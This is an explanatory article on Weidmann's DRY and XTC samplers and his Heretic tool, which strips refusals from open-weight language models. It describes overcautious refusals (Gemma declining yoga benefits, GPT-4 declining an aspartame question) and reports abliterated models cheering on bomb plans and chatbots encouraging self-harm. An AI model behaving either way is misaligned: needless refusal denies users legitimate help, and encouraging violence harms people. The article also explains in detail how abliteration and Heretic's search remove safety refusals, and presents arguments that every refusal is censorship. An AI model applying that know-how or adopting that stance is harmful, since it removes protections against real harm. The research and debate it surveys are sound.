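# Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, his Heretic tool, and the dispute over refusals in open-weight language models

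## Who was Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, and what do his DRY and XTC samplers do?

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who signed his code p-e-w, was a German open-source developer. He wrote software for people who run language models on their own computers. He described himself as a mathematician by training who had become mostly a software engineer and architect, on his On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences wiki profile, *User:Philipp Emanuel Weidmann*. In 2024 he designed DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") and XTC ("Exclude Top Choices"), two methods that change how a program picks the next word from a language model's output. In 2025 he released Heretic, a program that edits a model so that it stops refusing requests. He ended his work on Heretic on 28 November 2026 and died within days.

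Heretic drew Weidmann into a dispute about AI safety. His DRY and XTC samplers are older and far less contentious. They act at the last stage of text generation, after the model has calculated the probability of each possible next token.

### From scores to words

A language model works in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. Raising e to each logit and dividing each result by their sum turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Separate code, the sampler, then picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. Subtracting d from one token's logit multiplies that token's odds by e^(−d), whatever the other scores are, so subtracting 1 leaves 37% of the odds and subtracting 3 leaves 5%.

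The simplest sampler picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Programs usually add truncation, which removes the least likely tokens. For example, top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 0.9, and min-p drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. Temperature flattens or sharpens the whole distribution.

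The company behind a commercial chatbot runs the model and its sampler on its own servers and decides which controls users get. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its learned parameters, called weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, swap its sampler or change its weights. Developers train most open-weight models to decline certain requests, typically ones they consider harmful, and a reply that does so is called a refusal. The tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, which Heretic changes but DRY and XTC do not.

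### DRY: a penalty on continuing a repeat

Language models sometimes fall into a loop and repeat the same line until they reach the length limit. The usual explanation comes from *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2022), which found that each time a sentence recurs, it becomes more likely to recur again. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) extended the measurement to as many as 200 repetitions on eleven open-weight models. The odds of the next looping token rose steeply over the first few repetitions, then kept rising slowly on most models.

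Truncation makes looping worse. Under top-p at 0.9, once the looping token has a probability of 90% or more, it is the only candidate left, so the model cannot leave the loop. Depending on the model, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages that Chen and Wang tested ended up in that state, while none did under plain random sampling. Turning truncation off doesn't help much, though, because the probability of leaving the loop can still be tiny. At a temperature of 0.6 with no truncation, the small model Qwen3-4B still looped to the limit in 53 of 360 attempts at structured output, compared with 59 under its normal settings.

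Older remedies for repetition lower the score of any token that has already appeared. A repetition penalty rescales the token's logit, a presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount, and a frequency penalty subtracts more with each occurrence. None of them takes the order of tokens into account. The word "the" has nearly always appeared already, as have the comma and, in a chat, the speakers' names, so a penalty strong enough to break a loop also pushes the model away from ordinary grammar. NovelAI's *Repetition Penalty Whitelist* lists the many tokens that the commercial writing service had to exempt from its own penalty, including "the", "a", "not", "is", the comma, the line break and all ten digits.

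Weidmann proposed DRY in pull request no. 5677 to text-generation-webui, a browser interface for running models locally. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which its maintainer can accept.) DRY looks at the end of the text so far and searches for earlier places where the same run of tokens occurs. Whatever token came next on that earlier occasion would now extend the repeat, so DRY lowers the logit of that token by

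penalty = multiplier × base^(match length − allowed length)

and leaves the rest of the vocabulary alone. If several earlier passages match, the longest match counts.

Suppose a story contains the words "that night the old man walked down to the harbour", and a few pages later the text reads "and again the old man walked down". If each word is one token, the last five tokens match the earlier passage, and "to" would continue the repeat. With a multiplier of 0.8, a base of 1.75 and an allowed length of 2, the penalty is 0.8 × 1.75³, or about 4.29. That cuts the odds of "to" to about 1.4% of what they were. If "to" had a probability of 90% before, it now has about 11%, so the repeat is still possible but unlikely.

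| Match length (tokens) | Penalty on the logit | Share of the odds that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 45% |
| 3 | 1.40 | 25% |
| 4 | 2.45 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 4.29 | 1.4% |
| 6 | 7.50 | 0.06% |
| 7 | 13.1 | 0.0002% |

text-generation-webui's *DRY* commit sets the default base to 1.75, the allowed length to 2 and the multiplier to zero, so DRY does nothing until a user raises the multiplier. Weidmann recommended a multiplier of 0.8. With that setting, a match of exactly two tokens already receives a penalty of 0.8, so the name "allowed length" is a little misleading.

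Some text needs to repeat, such as the line break, name and colon that may open every turn in a chat log. A rule against repeats would soon start to garble the names, so DRY has sequence breakers, which by default are the line break, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. DRY never penalizes the breakers themselves, and a match cannot extend back across one.

### How well DRY works

Text-generation-webui, llama.cpp and ExLlamaV2, three widely used programs for running models locally, all added DRY. The llama.cpp change is titled *llama : add DRY sampler*. Users of vLLM, a program for serving models to many people at once, requested it too. For two years, the evidence for DRY came mainly from user reports. In an early example, *DRY sampler performance optimization*, belladoreai (2024) considered DRY a significant improvement in preventing repetition and worked on making it faster.

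In August 2026, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues published controlled tests of DRY in *Don't Repeat Yourself*. Weidmann supplied the method and the original code, and a co-author ran the experiments. They generated 16,566 texts with three small models and counted how often the chosen token extended a repeat of at least four tokens. This happened at 12.4% of steps without any control, 8.3% with an ordinary repetition penalty and 6.5% with DRY, a cut of 47% from the uncontrolled rate. A placebo that intervened as often as DRY but on random tokens changed almost nothing (12.1%), which is good evidence that DRY's effect comes from matching repeated sequences. Forbidding every repeated four-token sequence gave the lowest rate, 4.3%, but on the larger Llama-3-70B it lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by about 11 points, compared with a tenth of a point for DRY.

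In a blind comparison of 600 pairs of texts, raters judged DRY better than no control at avoiding loops in 48% of cases and worse in 7%. When the team removed the breakers, the share of steps at which DRY penalised a token that the format required rose from 1.2% to 28.4%, and tables and dialogue got worse.

Weidmann and colleagues concluded that DRY is safe to leave on by default in general-purpose chat. An independent test that Chen and Wang published two months later makes that hard to accept, at least for small models. DRY lowered Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500 from 83.0% to 68.8% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 50.2% to 38.8%. On GSM8K, an easier set of maths problems, the losses were 2.5 and 5.1 points. A derivation has to copy expressions from one line to the next, and DRY interferes with this copying. In one case, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a+5)(b+2) but gave (a+5)(a+2) as its final answer.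 When a user explicitly asked for verbatim repetition, DRY reduced the success rate from above 90% to about 10%.

Part of the gap between the two papers comes from the settings. Weidmann's team set DRY to look back over 1,024 tokens, while Chen and Wang used 4,096. Qwen3-4B scored five points higher on MATH-500 with the shorter window, but still 9.2 points below its normal score. The rest of the gap probably comes from smaller models and harder problems.

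Chen and Wang also found that breakers can stop DRY from ending a loop. Some loops consist of short fields, such as records in a data file, with never more than six tokens between breakers. The match restarts after each breaker, so it never exceeds five tokens and the penalty never exceeds 4.29, however often the record repeats. After enough rounds, the looping token's lead is larger than the penalty. They tested this by inserting colons into repeated sentences at fixed intervals. With a colon after every six tokens, 61% of the loops that top-p had sealed stayed sealed under DRY, compared with 0.2% when the colons came after every eight.

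The same pattern appeared in free generation. Across six models, DRY reduced the number of loops from 448 to 199, and none of the 199 had a stretch of more than seven tokens without a breaker. So DRY roughly halves looping, as Weidmann's own paper reported, and the loops it misses are mostly in structured output. The original experiments were poorly suited to detecting loops that continue for a long time, because the main benchmark stopped each text at 256 tokens, while Chen and Wang let theirs run to 3,000.

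Their fix keeps the breakers and adds a second penalty, which grows with the number of times the same continuation has already occurred. On 1,800 structured texts, it cut loops from 167 under DRY to 34, none of which ran to the length limit. When they used that count in place of DRY's own formula, maths accuracy returned to normal.

### XTC: dropping the obvious choice

DRY only catches word-for-word repetition. A model can avoid that and still produce the same stock phrases and the same plot every time. Weidmann's second sampler targets this problem. *Exclude Top Choices (XTC)* (p-e-w, 2024), pull request no. 6335 to text-generation-webui, points out that the common samplers, apart from repetition penalties, never change the order of the tokens. Truncation removes the least likely tokens and temperature makes the probabilities more or less even, but the most likely token stays the most likely.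 Raising the temperature therefore gives more weight to poor candidates while the cliché remains the most likely choice.

XTC removes the most likely candidates for the next token. It has two settings, a threshold and a probability, for which Weidmann recommended 0.1 and 0.5. The probability setting is the chance that XTC acts at each step, so at 0.5 it acts on about half of the steps. When it acts, it removes every token whose probability reaches the threshold, except the least likely of them. If fewer than two tokens reach the threshold, it does nothing.

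Suppose five candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05, and the threshold is 0.1. The first three meet the threshold, so XTC removes the first two and keeps the third. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.25, raises the third token from 0.12 to 0.48, making it the most likely, and raises the other two to 0.32 and 0.20.

XTC adds no new candidates and preserves the relative odds of those that remain. It always leaves at least one token with a reasonably high probability. Where only one continuation makes sense, as after "2 + 2 =", normally only one token reaches the threshold, so XTC removes nothing. But XTC doesn't remove unlikely tokens, and they become more probable when it removes the top choices. In the example, the two weakest candidates went from 13% of the probability to 52%, which would badly damage the output if they were garbage. p-e-w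 therefore strongly recommended running XTC after truncation, which removes garbage tokens first.

In the discussion under the pull request, a user called LostRuins asked about a step where one token has 85% and the next 11%. Both pass the threshold, so XTC discards the first token even though it is almost eight times as likely as the second. Weidmann did not add a special rule for this. When asked for more controls, he replied that the two existing settings could already weaken XTC as much as anyone liked. Its effect fades as the probability setting approaches zero or the threshold approaches 0.5, since two tokens cannot both have more than half of the total probability. He wanted people to be able to look at a distribution and see at once what XTC would do to it.

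His own evidence at that stage was one short story per setting, about a wizard who loses his magic. With XTC, the model replaced the stock fantasy name "Eldoria" with "Eldrida", which he counted as a win. Other users were enthusiastic but reported problems. RedDragonGecko found that XTC dramatically improved a large Mistral model's creative writing but made the model "much dumber", with frequent slips such as "He got out of the car and drove off." Weidmann blamed the top token probabilities in Mistral models, which were so close together that too many sensible tokens qualified for removal, and suggested a higher threshold. Another user saw texts run on far too long and suspected that XTC was removing the token that ends a reply. Weidmann had not seen this himself, but the version of XTC that he and his co-authors described in 2026 includes an optional safeguard that cancels the removal when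 it would delete such a token.

Weidmann also co-wrote the XTC paper, *XTC* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026), and Chen and Wang's independent tests did not cover XTC. On creative prompts, XTC raised the share of distinct two-word sequences by 11% to 15% across four models. In a blind study with 150 raters and 100 writing prompts, the raters preferred the XTC text for creativity in 62.3% of comparisons and the ordinary text in 21.0%. On general quality, the XTC text tied or won in 84.4% of comparisons. The study used XTC at full strength, acting at every step where two tokens qualified, so the results do not depend on a weak setting.

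The comparison with temperature supports Weidmann's original argument fairly directly. On Llama 3.3 70B, XTC at his recommended settings increased variety by 13.5% and lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 81.2% to 79.5%. Raising the temperature enough to get about the same variety lowered it to 72.4%. The paper gives no margins of error, though the seven-point gap between XTC and temperature is large.

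XTC is harmful when the most likely token is the right one. If a model gives 70% to the correct year of a battle and 15% to a wrong one, XTC removes the correct year whenever it acts. Code is also vulnerable, since a single odd token can break a program. Weidmann and colleagues found that code failed its tests significantly more often when XTC acted on more than 15% of the eligible steps, and they put the limit for extracting structured data at 20%. Weidmann had recommended 50% to users, well above both figures. In the paper, he and his colleagues advise keeping XTC mainly for open-ended writing.

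## How does Heretic remove refusals, and how well does it work?

Heretic removes refusals by changing a small part of a model's weights, using abliteration, a method other people had developed the year before. In a discussion on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open-weight models, Weidmann called Heretic "not a novel technique but a program" that performs a refined version of abliteration. His contribution was to make the program find a good edit automatically.

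### The refusal direction

A language model represents each token of a request as a list of numbers, often thousands long, and each layer adjusts that list. These numbers are the model's internal activity. Just as two numbers mark a point on a map, a list of thousands marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared these points in 13 open-weight chat models. For each model they took the average point for harmful requests and the average point for harmless ones. The arrow from the harmless average to the harmful average gives the refusal direction. (They calculated several candidate arrows per model and kept the one that controlled refusals best.)

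To test whether refusals depended on this direction, they erased it. Suppose the refusal direction points due north on a map. Erasing it moves a point that lies 3 km east and 4 km north to 3 km east and 0 km north, and its east-west position stays the same. In general, if r is an arrow of length one in the refusal direction and x is the model's activity, erasing the direction gives

x′ = x − (x · r) r

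where x · r measures how far x extends along r. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and with the direction erased they refused far fewer. Adding the arrow had the opposite effect and made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Since erasing the direction stops refusals and adding it produces them, it is a cause of refusing and not just a by-product.

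Abliteration permanently builds the same subtraction into the weights, so that the model no longer produces any activity along the refusal direction. Because it requires no retraining, it takes much less computation than earlier ways of removing refusals.

Erasing the direction worked better with some models and prompts than with others. On HarmBench, a test set of harmful requests, the edited Qwen models complied with 78% to 84% of the requests. The edited Llama-2 models complied with 61% to 80%, but with only 4% to 23% when Llama-2's standard safety instructions came before the request. So something other than the erased direction could still make those models refuse.

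Later work suggests that the single-direction account is too simple. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two of the main results. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that many directions, which together form a multidimensional cone, can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model can still represent a request as harmful after it has stopped refusing it. However, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment by Joad and colleagues in which steering a model along distinct refusal directions had almost the same effect. Refusal may well be largely removable through one direction even if it occupies several dimensions.

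### From hand-tuning to a search

Several programs performed abliteration before Heretic, including FailSpy's abliterator, ErisForge and DECCP, which targeted the refusals trained into Chinese models. The hard part was choosing where to edit a model and how strongly, which users typically did by hand. The refusal direction is only a difference between two averages, so it also includes activity that the model uses for ordinary requests. A stronger edit therefore removes more refusals but also disturbs other answers more.

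Jim Lai, another independent developer, reduced the side effects with two refinements. The first removes the part of the refusal direction that overlaps with the model's typical activity on harmless requests. The second keeps the overall size of the edited weights the same, so that later layers receive signals of the strength they were trained on. In *Heretic 1.2 released*, Weidmann (posting as -p-e-w-) credited Lai with the technique and a contributor called spikymoth with adding it to Heretic.

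Weidmann replaced the hand-tuning with an automatic search. Heretic tries many versions of the edit, gives each two scores, and uses the results to decide which version to try next. One score is the number of refusals on a set of harmful test requests, which Heretic counts by looking for stock phrases near the start of each reply. The other is how much the edit changes the model's response to harmless requests. Usually no version is best on both. One might leave ten refusals and change little else, while another leaves three and changes more. The search can discard any version that another beats on both scores, but someone still has to choose among the rest.

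PyPI (2026), the public index of Python software, dates Heretic 1.0 to 16 November 2025 and version 1.3 to 5 May 2026. Weidmann wrote on the project's page, *Heretic* (p-e-w), that using the program required no understanding of how a language model works internally.

### What the scores mean

The second score is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the original model gives option i the probability P(i) and the edited model gives it Q(i), the divergence is

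D = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the edited model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4), or 0.108 − 0.086, which is about 0.02. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Heretic calculates this divergence for only the first token of each reply and averages it over a set of harmless requests.

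Weidmann's main evidence was a table comparing his version of Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, with two versions that other developers had made by hand.

| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Refusals (of 100) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | 0 |
| Hand-made, by mlabonne | 3 | 1.04 |
| Hand-made, by huihui-ai | 3 | 0.45 |
| Heretic | 3 | 0.16 |

All three edits removed refusals equally well, so Heretic's advantage is its lower divergence from the original model, shown in the last column. In the two-token example, a divergence of 0.16 corresponds to the first token's probability falling from 0.7 to about 0.42, while 0.45 corresponds to a fall to about 0.25 and 1.04 to a fall to about 0.10. Even the Heretic version therefore differs noticeably from the original, though much less than the other two.

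The comparison favours Heretic in one respect, because its search is designed to lower these same two scores. Heretic also uses the same 100 requests to guide its search and to produce its standard refusal count, so the count will tend to be lower than it would be on new requests. p-e-w himself cautioned that such metrics "are no substitute for human evaluation".

### The first independent comparison

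A month after Heretic's release, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared it with DECCP, ErisForge and FailSpy's tool on 16 models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Heretic ran on all 16, DECCP on 11, ErisForge on nine and FailSpy's tool on five, although Young did not try every combination. He measured refusals and KL divergence for eight models edited with Heretic, and compared three of those with their originals on standard tests. The largest losses were on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

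| Model edited with Heretic | Refusals (of 100) | KL divergence | Change in GSM8K score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 2 | 0.076 | no baseline |
| DeepSeek-7B | 16 | 0.043 | −4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 16 | 0.317 | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.056 | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 0.210 | not tested |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 25 | 0.248 | −18.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 1.646 | not tested |
| StableLM-2-12B | 54 | 1.605 | not tested |

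Only Zephyr, which its developers had trained without explicit attention to safety, came close to the 3 refusals per 100 prompts in Weidmann's table. Heretic changed the two most resistant models a great deal but still left about half of their refusals.

The maths results are more damaging to Weidmann's case, because low KL divergence was supposed to indicate that a model had kept its abilities. DeepSeek-7B had the lowest divergence and lost more than four points, while Mistral-7B had a divergence seven times as high and lost almost nothing. Yi-1.5-9B fell from 70.9% to 52.1%. A maths answer depends on many correct steps, and a measurement on the first token cannot detect an error in a later step.

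On the same three models, DECCP lowered GSM8K scores by an average of 0.13 points, ErisForge by 0.28 and Heretic by 7.81. Most of Heretic's average drop comes from Yi. Young did not compare the tools at equal levels of refusal removal, so DECCP and ErisForge may have done better partly because they edited the models more lightly. Every tool changed general knowledge and common sense scores by less than two points.

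### Forty-two modified models

By November 2026 Heretic had reached version 2.0, and its default method no longer used a refusal direction. The new method, which Weidmann called Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), adjusts parts of the model so that harmful requests produce internal activity resembling that of harmless requests, while activity on harmless requests stays unchanged. ARA does not depend on refusal having a particular shape inside the model.

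Young's 2026 study tested version 2.0 on ten models, made up of five pairs of an older and a newer release. He applied four methods to every model and a fifth to the two smallest, which produced 42 modified models. He gave each modified model 972 harmful requests that were not used to select the edits. A separate language model, WildGuard, classified each reply as a refusal or not.

By WildGuard's count, the unedited models refused 80% of the requests and the modified models refused 31.5%. For the modified models, counting stock phrases in the first 100 tokens, as Heretic does, gave a refusal rate of 32.0%. Counting them in the full text, up to 512 tokens, gave 39.9%. The extra eight points come mostly from long answers that comply with the request but add a warning or disclaimer later, which WildGuard does not count as refusals. The close match between 31.5% and 32.0% is partly luck, since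 those two counts differed by an average of seven points on individual models, in both directions.

These figures are ten times as high as Weidmann's 3 in 100 for several reasons. His table describes one model, and the count came from the kind of requests that Heretic tunes itself on. Young used new requests from five sources and averaged over strong and weak methods. He also accepted only versions of each model with a KL divergence of at most 0.1, which would have excluded Weidmann's Gemma version at 0.16.

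On average, the ten models still refused 52% of requests after the basic refusal-direction edit, 21% after the version with Lai's refinements, and 13% after ARA. In Young's 2025 study, Qwen2.5-7B had refused 42 of 100 requests after Heretic edited it. In the newer study, it refused 14% with Lai's refinements and 5% with ARA, both at a much lower divergence than the earlier edit. The two studies used different requests and counted refusals differently, but a gap this large suggests that Heretic had improved.

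People can do better than 32%. Young tested eight modified models published by other people, and four of them refused less often than his own best version of the same model. One edit of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's best, and its average score on five ability tests was within a point of the original model's. A skilled and persistent user could realistically reach Weidmann's figure of 3 in 100 on at least some models.

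### Do newer models resist more?

Weidmann thought that they did. When he proposed ARA, he wrote that ordinary abliteration usually worked easily on older models but tended to be "woefully inadequate" on the latest generation. To test this with Young's pairs, the table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the newer model's refusal rate was on the 972 requests.

| Older and newer model | Unedited | After direction-based edits | After ARA |
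|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The OLMo pair fits Weidmann's account well. Before editing, the two models refused about equally often. After the edit with Lai's refinements, the older model still refused 3.6% of requests and the newer one 65.0%. After ARA, the figures were 13.3% and 10.8%. The large Qwen pair is evidence against his account, because ARA worked less well on the newer model than the direction-based edits did. In the Mistral pair, the newer model was no harder to edit than the older one.

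Much of this variation could be chance. The search has a random element, and when Young repeated it on the smallest pair, the share of refused requests changed by a median of 9.4 points and by 25.2 in one case, and the 14.2-point increase under ARA disappeared. The OLMo result for direction-based edits was the only increase that stood out from this noise under both of Young's estimates of it. Even there, someone had already published an edit of Olmo-3.1-32B that refused only 0.7% of the requests. Newer models are therefore not reliably harder to edit, though a given method can fail badly on a particular model.

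### Answers that are not refusals

A model can stop refusing without giving a useful answer. A reply that changes the subject or offers vague generalities contains none of the stock refusal phrases, so Heretic's search counts it as a success. One commenter on Hugging Face objected that Heretic removed only overt refusals and left a model's capacity for deception intact. Weidmann replied that a planned plugin system would allow better detection of refusals, which might help. For the four larger pairs in Young's 2026 study, one automatic judge rated 75% of the non-refusals as harmful, and WildGuard rated 56% of them as harmful. The rest include harmless and evasive replies, and the 512-token limit cut off many others.

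Losses of ability were smaller than in 2025. Across five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and programming, the 42 models' average changes ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. Some individual scores fell further, and OLMo-2-32B lost 13.2 points on one programming test after ARA. The KL divergence of the first token again did not predict which models would lose ability. Divergence measured over whole answers predicted this moderately well, which suggests that Heretic's search would work better with a different second score.

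Abliteration also cannot add knowledge that a model lacks. Young cites an experiment with security tasks in which erasing one direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, while its score on the tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. A low refusal count is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous a modified model is, especially for a small model with little knowledge of the subject.

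The search can also target other model behaviors that a program can score, and the project later expanded to include some of them. PyPI listed version 1.3 as a tool for "censorship removal", but a later copy of the repository, *heretic* (Vinay-Umrethe), also describes it as a way to suppress "slop", the users' word for clichéd machine prose, and to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user.

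## Why did Weidmann call refusals censorship, and how was his work received?

Weidmann called refusals "censorship" whatever the request. On Heretic's main page, p-e-w gave "safety alignment", in quotation marks, as another name for censorship. He made several independent arguments for this view across an NPR interview in May 2026, the project's website and a call for help on GitHub.

### A tool like a search engine

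In the NPR interview, which appears in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Weidmann described AI as a system that processes and retrieves information, like a search engine. People can use such a system in many ways, and he called criminal use "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". A user called com2kid had made a similar case in November 2025 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Com2kid argued that models learn from public information, and that an introductory chemistry course teaches more dangerous knowledge than anything a model refuses to say.

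But a model can do much of the work that a search engine leaves to the user, who must understand the pages and fit them together. It can also adapt the result to the user's circumstances and answer follow-up questions. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines "uplift" as how far a response moves someone toward an outcome they could not otherwise have reached, or not as quickly or reliably. By that definition, even public information can give uplift if the response saves someone time or helps them avoid mistakes.

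Samuel Hunter was more worried about encouragement, which a list of search results doesn't provide. Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium that the US Department of Homeland Security supports, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to a plan to build a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm. He feared the effect on a person with no other social connection.

Three points partly answer this concern. Refusals do not reliably stop chatbots from encouraging harm, since parents have accused ordinary chatbots, with their safeguards in place, of encouraging children to harm themselves. A small modified model may also know too little to be more useful than a web search. Unrestricted models have legitimate uses too. Hunter mentioned police simulations of terrorist attacks, and Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, mentioned cybersecurity research.

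The comparison with a search engine therefore works fairly well for looking up a fact but badly for planning something over a long conversation, and it gets weaker as models get better. Calling a model a tool explains why some people will misuse it, but whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents and how much it hinders everyone else.

### Who decides what is acceptable

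Weidmann also complained to NPR that a "very small set of entities", meaning the big companies with proprietary models, decides what is acceptable. He said this created "a stifling intellectual climate" that he did not want to work in. Hacker News user joshcsimmons praised Heretic for the same reason, writing that people were giving up their own moral standing for the values of a model's creators.

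Some of the refusals users described there were plainly silly. GPT-4 had declined to tell pants2 how much aspartame it would take to sweeten the ocean, on the grounds that sweetening it would harm the ecosystem. After watching an Agatha Christie film, another user, andy99, had needed several attempts to persuade the model that a question about chloroform was innocent. The user added that newer models handled such requests much better.

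The usual objection is that a company limiting its own product is not a censor in the way a state is, because it cannot punish speakers or close other outlets. In the Hacker News thread, a commenter called flufluflufluffy could not see how a product that fails to work as a customer wants is an assault on freedom when people can still learn things elsewhere. Another commenter argued that a language model is not a person and has no free speech to lose.

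The reply to this last point was that freedom of speech includes the freedom to listen, so the right at stake belongs to the person asking. That is a good answer, but it doesn't address the difference between a company and a state. Zr01 came closer to doing so by comparing AI with cars and credit cards, which were optional until society reorganised around them. If the same happens with AI, telling people to use something else will no longer be realistic.

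The disagreement therefore depends largely on how easily a person can go elsewhere after a refusal. In 2026 this was still fairly easy, because people could search the web and companies in several countries published open-weight models. Weidmann's argument would be much stronger if a handful of assistants had replaced other ways of finding information.

Commenters in the thread also argued at length about companies' motives. One said that when companies talk about AI safety they mean brand safety, since none of them wants its name in the news after a bombing. Another answered that chatbots had encouraged suicides, including those of children, and that many people sincerely want to prevent this. Neither point settles whether a given refusal is justified, because a rule may protect someone or be foolish whatever the motive behind it.

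### What researchers have found about political refusals

The best independent support for Weidmann's view concerns politics. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about a wide range of political figures, in all six official languages of the United Nations. They counted refusals, error messages and canned denials as "hard censorship", and answers that left out or played down key facts as "soft censorship". They found widespread censorship, mostly tailored to the provider's domestic audience. It was usually either hard or soft, and rarely both at once.

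Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann, researchers at LMU Munich, reached a related conclusion by argument. In their position paper, *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, they argue that any method that reliably makes a model withhold dangerous information can also make it withhold legitimate information. The paper won an award at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026) gives some of their examples. DeepSeek's models do not freely answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, and Chinese regulations require AI providers to make their models refuse certain requests. Ball and Hackemann extend the warning to private companies, citing the debates about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok.

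Both works make Weidmann's use of the word "censorship" seem less unusual. Noels and colleagues apply it to private companies' models in the West, and Ball and Hackemann see the same danger in those companies' choices. But neither work supports applying it to every refusal. Ball and Hackemann accept that a model should not help someone build a bomb, but they worry that the method works equally well for other ends. They recommend better tests for censorship, openness about what a model withholds, and a more diverse range of providers. The last recommendation is close to Weidmann's worry about a small set of companies. But Noels and colleagues measured what models said about politicians, so their results are not evidence of a stifling climate among the people who use them.

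Heretic is also a poor remedy for much of what these researchers describe. Its search cannot detect an answer that leaves something out. It also cannot restore facts that a developer removed from the training data, which Ball and Hackemann list as one way to control a model. Filters that a company runs around its model disappear when someone runs the published weights at home, with or without Heretic. A Hacker News user called fer said that in the first DeepSeek release, the model itself discussed Taiwan, but the company's app replaced the answer partway through.

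### Power and the strongest models

Weidmann's most ambitious argument was political. He told NPR that there was "too much power in AI" and that allowing only the powerful to have unrestricted models would "lock in power structure forever". On Hugging Face, the Heretic Project lists "democratization of AI" among its interests.

However, Heretic works only on models whose weights are public. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), which reprints a Financial Times report, says that outsiders cannot easily apply the technique to Claude or ChatGPT. The companies behind them therefore keep control of their strongest models, however many open-weight models Heretic edits. NPR's report gives an example from cybersecurity, where closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos had begun to write code that exploits software flaws as well as find the flaws. Security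 researchers thought that companies using closed models for defence might keep an advantage over attackers using open ones. Removing refusals from open models does not reduce that advantage, because it comes from the closed models' greater ability.

Weidmann's defenders can point to how short a lead closed models had over open-weight ones. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, put the lead at less than a year, and the Financial Times put the historical gap at six to twelve months. Removing the refusals added very little time. Weidmann said he had done it to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. On these figures, modified models give the public roughly what the powerful had a year earlier, so the powerful do not have a permanent monopoly.

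However, this works only while companies keep publishing weights, and the companies that decide this are much the same small set that Weidmann distrusted. Wider access also gives power to people who want to hurt others. His argument reasonably supports having good open-weight models, but it is a weaker case for removing every refusal from them, since models don't refuse most of what ordinary people need to keep up with the powerful.

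In a GitHub discussion, Weidmann wrote that the Heretic Project was "under attack" as authoritarian attitudes towards AI grew around the world. Above this he quoted Giordano Bruno, the philosopher burned for heresy in 1600, who told his judges that they perhaps passed sentence with more fear than he felt in receiving it. Nearly everything Heretic relied on, including its code, modified models and users' chat rooms, was hosted on a few American platforms, and Weidmann wanted all of it to survive if one of them removed it. The project later put copies of its releases on IPFS, a network in which many separate computers can hold the same file. His worry had some basis, since Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* describes how a notice on Meta's behalf led the project to withdraw its modified Llama models.

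### Whose instructions should a model follow?

The Heretic Project's website, *Take control of the most important technology of our time*, makes a simpler case, promising models that "always follow your instructions". Supporters of free software have long argued that people should control the programs on their own computers, and Weidmann published Heretic under a free-software licence, the GNU Affero General Public License. It is odd for a model's developer to keep the power to block what someone does with a lawfully downloaded model on their own machine.

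AnthonyMouse made a more technical argument for this view on Hacker News. Suppose a model ought to help Ukrainians and not Russians. The correct answer to a technical question is the same for both, and the model cannot determine which of them is asking. AnthonyMouse therefore argued that a model is in the wrong position to make moral judgements about its user. Another commenter, notarobot123, replied that some answers may be dangerous to give to anyone, and that disagreement over where to draw the line is no reason not to draw one.

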